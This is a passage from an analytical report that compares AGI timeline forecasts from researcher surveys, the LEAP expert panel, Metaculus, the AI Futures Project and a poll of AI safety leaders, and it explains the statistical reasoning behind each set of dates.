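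Views about current methods also depend on the level of ability in question. Alliancy reports that 69.6% thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, defined as AI well beyond the best human experts in many fields. Some respondents evidently trust current methods to match people but not to far surpass them. Fewer researchers accept a leader's claim that today's methods will lead to superintelligence than accept the same claim about AGI.

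All of this applies to the 103 people who answered, and it is a weak guide to anyone else. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 52.4% of 103 people, it comes to about 9.6 percentage points. The true share of researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough could then be anywhere from 43% to 62%, so the poll can't establish that they are a majority. Nor can it show that more researchers expect AGI within two years than think it already exists, since only two people separate the groups.

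That margin is a best case, because the formula covers only chance in a random draw, not any tendency of optimists or worriers to answer more often. If Cybernews reached an unusual group of researchers, its figures could be off by much more than ten points.

### From agreement to confidence

The share of people who agree with a statement is different from how likely they think it is. Consider two imaginary groups in which 76% call scaling "unlikely" to produce AGI. In the first, the doubters give it a 40% chance and everyone else gives it 80%. The average is

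0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 80% ≈ 50%.

In the second group, the doubters give it a 5% chance and everyone else gives it 60%, for an average of about 18%. AAAI's question would produce the same headline result for both groups, even though the first group's average is an even chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys such as ESPAI for asking researchers to predict the future, which they say hides uncertainty and diversity among scientists. They have some reason to be wary, since ESPAI's dates change greatly with the wording of the questions. But their own question also hides uncertainty. The 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable may include people who expect it in 2028 and people who expect it in 2200, and their answers don't distinguish between the two.

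Agreement questions are better than ESPAI's fitted curves at identifying people who believe AGI will never arrive. Cybernews offered "it cannot be achieved" as an answer, and four people (3.9%) chose it. With a count that small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 10%. This belief was also uncommon in Müller and Bostrom's survey more than a decade earlier.

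## Forecasting panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AGI is ever to arrive and, if it does, when. Superforecasters are people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. The typical member of either group thinks AGI will probably arrive this century, but doubts that it will arrive as soon as company leaders predict.

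### The tournament of 2022

The institute had already collected AGI forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants debated the questions in teams and wrote up the main arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

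The organisers used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's judgement as the test for AGI, asking how likely he was to affirm by a given year that it exists. The median superforecaster put the chance at about 1% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, so it would reach 50% sometime in the second half of the century. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended, so these forecasts are useful mainly as a baseline.

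The specialists were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Differences between the two groups' forecasts could therefore come from outlook as much as from knowledge. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

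### Who sits on LEAP

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Each month it sends the same people five or six forecasting questions, and it plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the members who took part in the first three monthly surveys, or waves:

| Group | Members | Where the institute found them |
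|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited AI authors; authors of top-rated conference papers |
| Industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models; staff of well-funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; an existing panel of US economists; conferences on AI |
| Policy specialists | 119 | Think tanks and research institutes such as RAND and Brookings |
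| Superforecasters | 60 | A list kept by the forecasting company Good Judgment |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | Participants in the institute's earlier studies |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. The institute tried to recruit the people a government would be most likely to consult, so LEAP's population differs from that of ESPAI, which invites everyone who has published at certain venues. Twelve of the experts had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The institute also let invitees recommend colleagues who met its standards.

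Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. Skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology with few precedents. Todd (2026) judges that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than experts did (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

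LEAP asks more of its members than a one-off survey does. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave and the median superforecaster 90, whereas ESPAI takes about fifteen. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports a probability p, the expected penalty is

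0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²,

which is smallest when p is 0.3. Exaggerating in either direction costs money on average. But the institute can't pay anyone this decade for being right about 2065, so the prizes encourage careful forecasts of AGI only indirectly, through habits that members form on nearer questions.

A panel's greatest advantage is that it can show whether people have changed their minds. ESPAI's dates can shift partly because each round reaches different respondents. LEAP avoids this problem when it compares the same members' answers in two waves, but some members leave. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by a further 4% in the third.

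LEAP is also subject to selection effects. The institute's lists held about 4,000 names, not counting people whom others recommended, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was lowest in industry, at 57 of 1,640. Murphy and colleagues found that people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

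They correct for this by weighting the answers. Roughly, an answer from someone with ties to effective altruism counts half as much (14 ÷ 28), and one from someone at a leading lab counts 2.25 times as much (18 ÷ 8). The actual weights also account for age, education and several other traits. Weighting hardly changed the results, which suggests that having too many effective altruists in the sample didn't skew them much. It is less able to correct for having too few lab staff, because it helps only if those who replied think like their colleagues who didn't.

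### The question about AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it does.

To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers become more productive with AI.

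A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines the event differently, as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This is stricter in one way, since beating the best tax lawyer is harder than beating one at the 90th percentile, but looser in another, since "the vast majority" of tasks allows gaps that "every occupation" doesn't. AI could easily meet the two definitions years apart.

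The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100. If they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and under the same assumption their median forecast reached 50% slightly earlier, by 2047.

These dates are all conditional, so 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives approximate unconditional ones:

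| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it gets there after

(62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) × 15 = 7.5 years,

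or in about 2058. The same multiplication gives the superforecasters a 40% chance by 2047.

These figures are approximate because the median of several products is not generally the product of the medians. Three made-up panellists show how far apart the two can be:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 60% | 50% | 30% |
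| Second panellist | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Third panellist | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own unconditional forecasts is 32%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the panellists ranked in the same order on both questions, so that whoever most doubted AGI would come also expected it latest. That is probably true of many people, but not everyone. The institute could remove the uncertainty by multiplying each person's two answers and publishing the median of the results.

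### What the AGI forecasts show

The 80% figure is unusually good evidence about the claim that AGI will come some day, because LEAP let people say how much they doubted it. Neither ESPAI's fitted curves nor O'Donovan and colleagues' question about inevitability could capture that. The median expert considers AGI likely this century but sees a 20% chance that a majority of the panel won't agree by 2100 that it exists. Some of that doubt may be about the panel, since AGI could exist without most members calling it that.

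For the same reason, the panel's dates could be later than the dates when its members expect the technology itself to arrive. Recognition usually takes time, and Cybernews found researchers already divided over whether AGI exists, despite a shared definition. If LEAP's members argued for three years over whether a product qualified as AGI, the forecast year would be the year a majority accepted that it did.

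This may partly explain why LEAP's unconditional 50% year is about 16 years later than ESPAI's 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, even though LEAP leaves out physical work, which should bring its date forward. LEAP requires a product on sale as well as agreement, while ESPAI's question is only about what is feasible if nothing seriously disrupts science. Another possible reason is that more than half of LEAP's experts are economists and policy specialists, although the first three waves suggest that this matters less than one might think.

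The LEAP panel expects AGI much later than company leaders do. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. The median LEAP expert gives it about a 20% chance by 2039, a decade after the end of his range. Hassabis's definition is also demanding, and if anything harder to satisfy than the panel's, so a looser definition doesn't explain the gap.

The forecasts are several months old. Panellists answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and by November several prominent forecasters had shortened their timelines, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. LEAP's next two waves covered other subjects. The ninth was about major risks such as global catastrophes and cybercrime, and the tenth was about possible benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

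### Do people in the industry give different answers?

LEAP is one of the few studies that could test whether AI company staff are more confident than outsiders, because it gives the same questions to both. The summary of the eighth wave doesn't break down the AGI dates by profession. For the first three waves, which included questions about AI's performance in mathematics, its use at work and its effect on society, Murphy and colleagues report that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were "small and rarely statistically significant".

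If that pattern holds for AGI, the confidence of company leaders is not typical of people who work in the industry, and a survey of published academics would be a better guide to industry opinion than it first appears.

The groups are too small to settle the matter, however. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for, or had helped to build models at, other prominent AI companies. If two groups of 76 people are each evenly split on a question, chance alone can make the measured gap between them wrong by about 16 percentage points. A moderate difference between industry staff and economists could therefore fail to reach statistical significance, and one confined to the staff of two or three companies would be almost impossible to detect.

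### How the same people changed their minds

The AGI question was new in the eighth wave, so it can't show a trend, but the institute also repeated a question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

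The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their expectations:

| | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New recruits can't have caused this change, since the comparison excludes them. The change is modest, though. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

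The share of these experts who considered a technology of the century the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did. Murphy and colleagues had found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in the first three waves. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than experts on two questions. Their AGI date was three years earlier, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

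The shift shows that the panel now takes AI more seriously than it did in 2025, but a higher level on the scale doesn't imply an earlier date for AGI. Someone could expect today's kind of AI to spread through the economy and matter as much as electricity without ever surpassing the best professionals in every desk job.

### Doubt within each expert and disagreement between them

Forecasts can vary widely because individual experts are unsure or because they disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues separated the two for the first three waves, using questions on which members gave a range as well as a central forecast. Uncertainty within individual experts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts for 51%.

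They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, pooled the curves, and applied a rule known as the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a forecast is spread. Suppose that one forecaster's curve for AGI is centred on 2035 and another's on 2065, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. Each individual variance is 15² = 225, so their average is 225. The two centres lie 15 years either side of their midpoint, 2050, so the variance of the means is also 15² = 225. The total is

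225 + 225 = 450,

which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 years. Half of the variation comes from the forecasters' own doubts and half from their disagreement, much as in LEAP.

If the two forecasters talked until they agreed on 2050, the 225 from their disagreement would disappear, but each would still be unsure by 15 years in either direction. If instead each became certain of their own date, the 225 from their individual uncertainty would disappear, but their dates would still be 30 years apart. When the two sources contribute equally, neither better arguments nor greater self-confidence alone would make the panel's forecasts precise.

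The even split is an average over quite different questions. In forecasts of AI's share of work hours, disagreement made up 35% of the variation for 2025 and 47% for 2030. In forecasts of sales of drugs discovered with AI, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040. The calculation also depends on the curves Murphy and colleagues fitted, especially at the extremes, where people gave no answers.

The published AGI dates, 2039 and 2065, leave out most of the disagreement among experts. They are the medians of the years panellists gave for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI, so the 26 years between them mostly reflect how unsure a typical expert is. If disagreement about AGI were as large as this uncertainty, as it was on the earlier questions, the full spread would be about √2 times as wide, or roughly 37 years. This is only an illustration, because the institute hasn't published the split between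 uncertainty and disagreement for AGI, but anyone who reads 2039 to 2065 as the range of expert opinion will underestimate that range.

### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's most criticised question, from its first wave, described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. They used the 23% as evidence that experts expect less from AI than company leaders do.

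The questionnaire asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so the panel had not given those probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares this to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

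The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished between the probability of rapid progress, the probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and the share of the panel that will choose it. Murphy and colleagues had asked for the share, described it in a footnote as something closer to the second, and reported it in the main text as the first. A panellist, Priya, can illustrate the difference. She sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

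0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%.

She would answer 10% if she instead named the single most likely result, and 25% if she misread the question as one about probability. Nobody can tell from the answers which approach each panellist took, and one superforecaster has admitted to misreading the question.

The institute asked the question this way because people in 2030 may dispute which scenario came true, but they can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. One of the report's authors also defended reading the answers as probabilities, arguing that the panel's collective judgement stands in for the truth. If everyone were certain to vote for the right scenario, Priya's expected share would be 25%, the same as her probability, but few people expect several hundred experts to be unanimous about AI.

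By 2 December 2025, three weeks after publication, the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the report. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. The institute also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. Its researchers say the error doesn't affect their main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal largely accepts this, since the question was one of 18, but notes that only a few of those were about AI progress in general.

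Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves, and the correction doesn't address that objection. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots unload dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected AI to stall had no lower option. Calling such an ambitious scenario "slow" might also lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

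The report's author replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. This defence is stronger for software than for robots. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, so the software part of the slow scenario was close to the panel's own forecast. It is unknown whether anchoring affected the answers. Testing this would require showing different scenarios to randomly chosen halves of the panel, as AI Impacts does with its questions. The institute says it is testing the effects of wording within LEAP.

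Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) separately argues that the institute's short post on the fifth wave lost the nuance of the full report. The subject was when AI will beat superforecasters, and Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells their predictions.

The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's future judgement, but it avoids the worst of the earlier confusion because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, and the institute reports the answer as that probability. Its results are also better evidence than the 23% figure for the claim that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, because panellists gave probabilities and dates for AGI directly.

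## Forecasting platforms, models and a poll of AI safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses LEAP's members, but anyone can join Metaculus, a website where people post and revise forecasts and earn points for accuracy. In late October 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the first "general" system was November 2030, based on about 1,900. Both dates are far earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, but Metaculus defines its milestones very differently.

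### The tests behind the Metaculus dates

Each Metaculus question requires a single AI system that can pass four tests. The tests for weakly general AI come from an early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The tests for general AI appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on another forecasting site.

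| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short language puzzles that require common sense | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam-style questions |
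| Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic hardware |

The system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't count. Developers can settle either question with a demonstration or with a confident, credible statement that their system could pass. The question's author and two AI experts of his choosing can rule on doubtful cases.

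Metaculus originally called the first of these milestones AGI, while conceding that it set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than another of its questions.

The Metaculus medians could be too early or too late as dates for AGI. All the tests are short, so an AI could pass them and still be unable to run a three-month project, something many office workers do. But a company could automate most desk work without teaching its model to play an old Atari game or build a toy Ferrari. Someone who expected that would give an earlier date for AGI under LEAP's definition than under Metaculus's.

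The results of the Turing tests depend on who runs them and how. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was human. They picked the AI 73% of the time. A two-hour test with a judge trying to expose the machine would be much harder to pass, and developers have little commercial reason to run one. Critics also doubt that all forecasters read these criteria. Some may just be giving a date for their own idea of AGI.

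### How the Metaculus dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The February 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the October 2025 figures come from *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020).

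The median for general AI moved more than three years later during 2025 and had moved most of the way back by October 2026. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for the easier milestone moved ten months later, while the median for the harder one moved eight months earlier. It is hard to see what news about AI would justify both changes. Perhaps some forecasters had become less sure that anyone would run the tests for the easier milestone.

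Both dates then moved earlier over three months, by about one year and two years respectively. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time, which probably influenced many forecasters.

Metaculus also publishes the range that holds the middle half of the combined forecast. For general AI, this range ran from October 2028 to June 2045 in October 2025, and from March 2028 to October 2036 a year later. The early end moved seven months earlier and the late end almost nine years earlier, so most of the change came from forecasters giving up very late dates.

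For weakly general AI, the range published in late October 2026 began on 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This can be valid because Metaculus dates the milestone from the first public description of the winning system, even if judges only accept it later. Forecasters put roughly a quarter of their combined probability on an already announced system turning out to qualify.

On another Metaculus question, the median forecast was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that can chat convincingly for two hours and assemble a model Ferrari. Adding medians is only approximate, and just 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so the conflict may arise partly because different people answered the two questions. But some forecasters may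 also expect AI to become superhuman at intellectual work before robots can do physical tasks like assembling the car.

Metaculus forecasters volunteer, so they probably include too many people who find rapid progress plausible, although in 2025 they moved their predicted dates later. Metaculus has no invitation list, so nobody can measure this bias the way LEAP's researchers did. Some users also don't take the site entirely seriously. In October 2025, its list of factors that might affect when weakly general AI arrives included an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

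### From time horizons to coding speed-ups

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on measured trends, then adjusts them using judgement. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is narrower than AGI, because such an AI could still be bad at law, management or even choosing which experiments to run.

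The project first predicted this milestone from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the doubling time determines when it will reach a chosen length. Growing from one hour to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes eleven doublings, which is 44 months at four months per doubling or about 60 months at five and a half.

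*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made almost exactly that change to the doubling time. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and newer models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

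Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. He cut it because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so a sizeable part of the shift came from his opinion of one model rather than from METR's data.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady pace or double faster and faster, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

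They therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the full model, each measure helps set how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) an automated coder requires. Revenue is easier to observe than a speed-up, but it can also grow because a company finds more customers for the same product.

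The authors prefer the speed-up, and their simple version of the calculation is easy to follow. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The time until a target is

doubling time × log₂[(target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)].

Suppose AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without it, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months. For AI to make them 10 times as fast, the excess must grow 18-fold, from 0.5 to 9. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

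Kokotajlo's own numbers happen to give the same wait. He put the present speed-up at 2 times and the level for an automated coder at 20 times, again with a five-month doubling time. The excess over normal speed has to grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028.

Some inputs change the result much more than others. If an automated coder corresponds to a 32-fold speed-up, as in the median case of the full model, the wait grows by less than four months. If the present speed-up is only 1.2-fold, the wait grows by about a year. If the doubling time is ten months, the wait doubles to 42 months.

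The evidence also conflicts on these inputs. In Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, the average speed-up was 4 times. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole.

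In Anthropic's staff surveys, the multiplier employees reported from using AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because one model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. But if they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change, so it is more reliable than the multipliers themselves.

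All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the same people chose the inputs and every method assumes that a recent trend will continue.

### The August and November forecasts

In August the three authors gave these dates for the automated coder:

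| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo worked from the same model and much of the same evidence, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years later. Their forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their probabilities for the same dates would be lower if they accounted for the chance that governments or companies slow it down.

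Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. With AI at that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland had predicted that the automated coder, an easier milestone, would arrive in 2030. According to thezvi, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had also been around 2030.

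The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This is the closest of their milestones to LEAP's definition of AGI.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This differs from the coding speed-up. Engineers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so a company's overall progress can speed up by less.

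METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, the case for a superhuman researcher in 2027 would be much weaker. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

thezvi thought the new dates moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also argued that forecasters should have changed their minds months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, some of the shift reflects growing trust in what the companies say about themselves.

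### How Kokotajlo's date became 2034

On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Further down, the article instead gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The early 2030s date doesn't match Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder either, which was late 2029 before the April update.

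The 2034 figure was also nine months old, dating from January, when Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The article gave readers the impression that he had become more doubtful, but he had been growing less doubtful since then. He had moved his date for the automated coder earlier twice, in April and August, and the November update followed within a month of the article.

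Observer had reported another date in April, saying that the *AI 2027* team now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. It linked the change to the team's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that progress was slower than in the scenario. The team publishes separate dates for coding, research and superintelligence, so its AGI forecast can seem to move by years depending on which date a journalist picks.

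### The poll of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees about AGI. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. As in AI Impacts' surveys, respondents had to consider what was feasible and ignore whether it would be adopted.

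The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a year later than 2045. About 73% thought AGI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and 22% thought it had that chance by 2030. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. One thought that construction workers, barbers and other people whose jobs need a human-like body made up more than a tenth of the workforce, in which case AI could not meet the definition without capable robots. Another would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs.

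When the results appeared online, a commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to see AI safety as urgent, and so are less likely to become leaders in it. People who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Another critic said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared particular views. One organiser accepted that the summit selected for concern about existential risk, but did not accept that this made the results uninformative.

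The answers on risk provide a little evidence about how choosing people for their concern about AI affects the poll's timelines. The median respondent saw a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk. The correlation was weak, at −0.25, but it might have been stronger if the poll had included people who see little risk. Selecting for concern could therefore still produce much earlier dates than a random sample of researchers would give.

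The wording may also explain some of the difference from AI Impacts' surveys. Its 2024 respondents put the automation of every occupation at 2098, while the summit's question covered only 90% of jobs. The last few per cent can matter a great deal, since Ross Gruetzemacher's respondents put the automation of 99% of human tasks 25 years later than that of 90%. But their date for 90% was 2043, still ten years after the summit's, so the looser definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

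### Comparing the dates

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Physical work required? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Weakly general AI (four short tests) | No | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | No | November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No | 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI (four harder tests) | One assembly task | November 2030 |
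| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Able to automate over 90% of jobs | Yes | 2033 |

The safety leaders look like the most cautious group, but their milestone requires the most physical work and their forecasts are the oldest. Metaculus users moved their date for general AI about two years earlier between July and October, so the summit's attendees may also give earlier dates now. Unlike the Metaculus questions and the summit's definition, the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

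These groups also share information. Metaculus has listed *AI 2027* among its featured topics, so its users have probably seen the AI Futures Project's arguments. The project relies on METR's measurements and on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Some of the confidence among outside forecasters may therefore come from people in the industry. If Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI helps them, the error could spread to forecasters who have nothing to sell.

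## The reasons forecasters give for early and late dates

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while LEAP's median forecasts give an even chance of AGI by about 2058. Forecasters' written reasons can show how much of this gap comes from the different milestones and how much from different beliefs about the technology, which the dates alone can't. LEAP asks its members to explain their forecasts, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves in 2025. Experts wrote about 460,000 of those words, averaging 92 per answer.

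### What LEAP's members wrote

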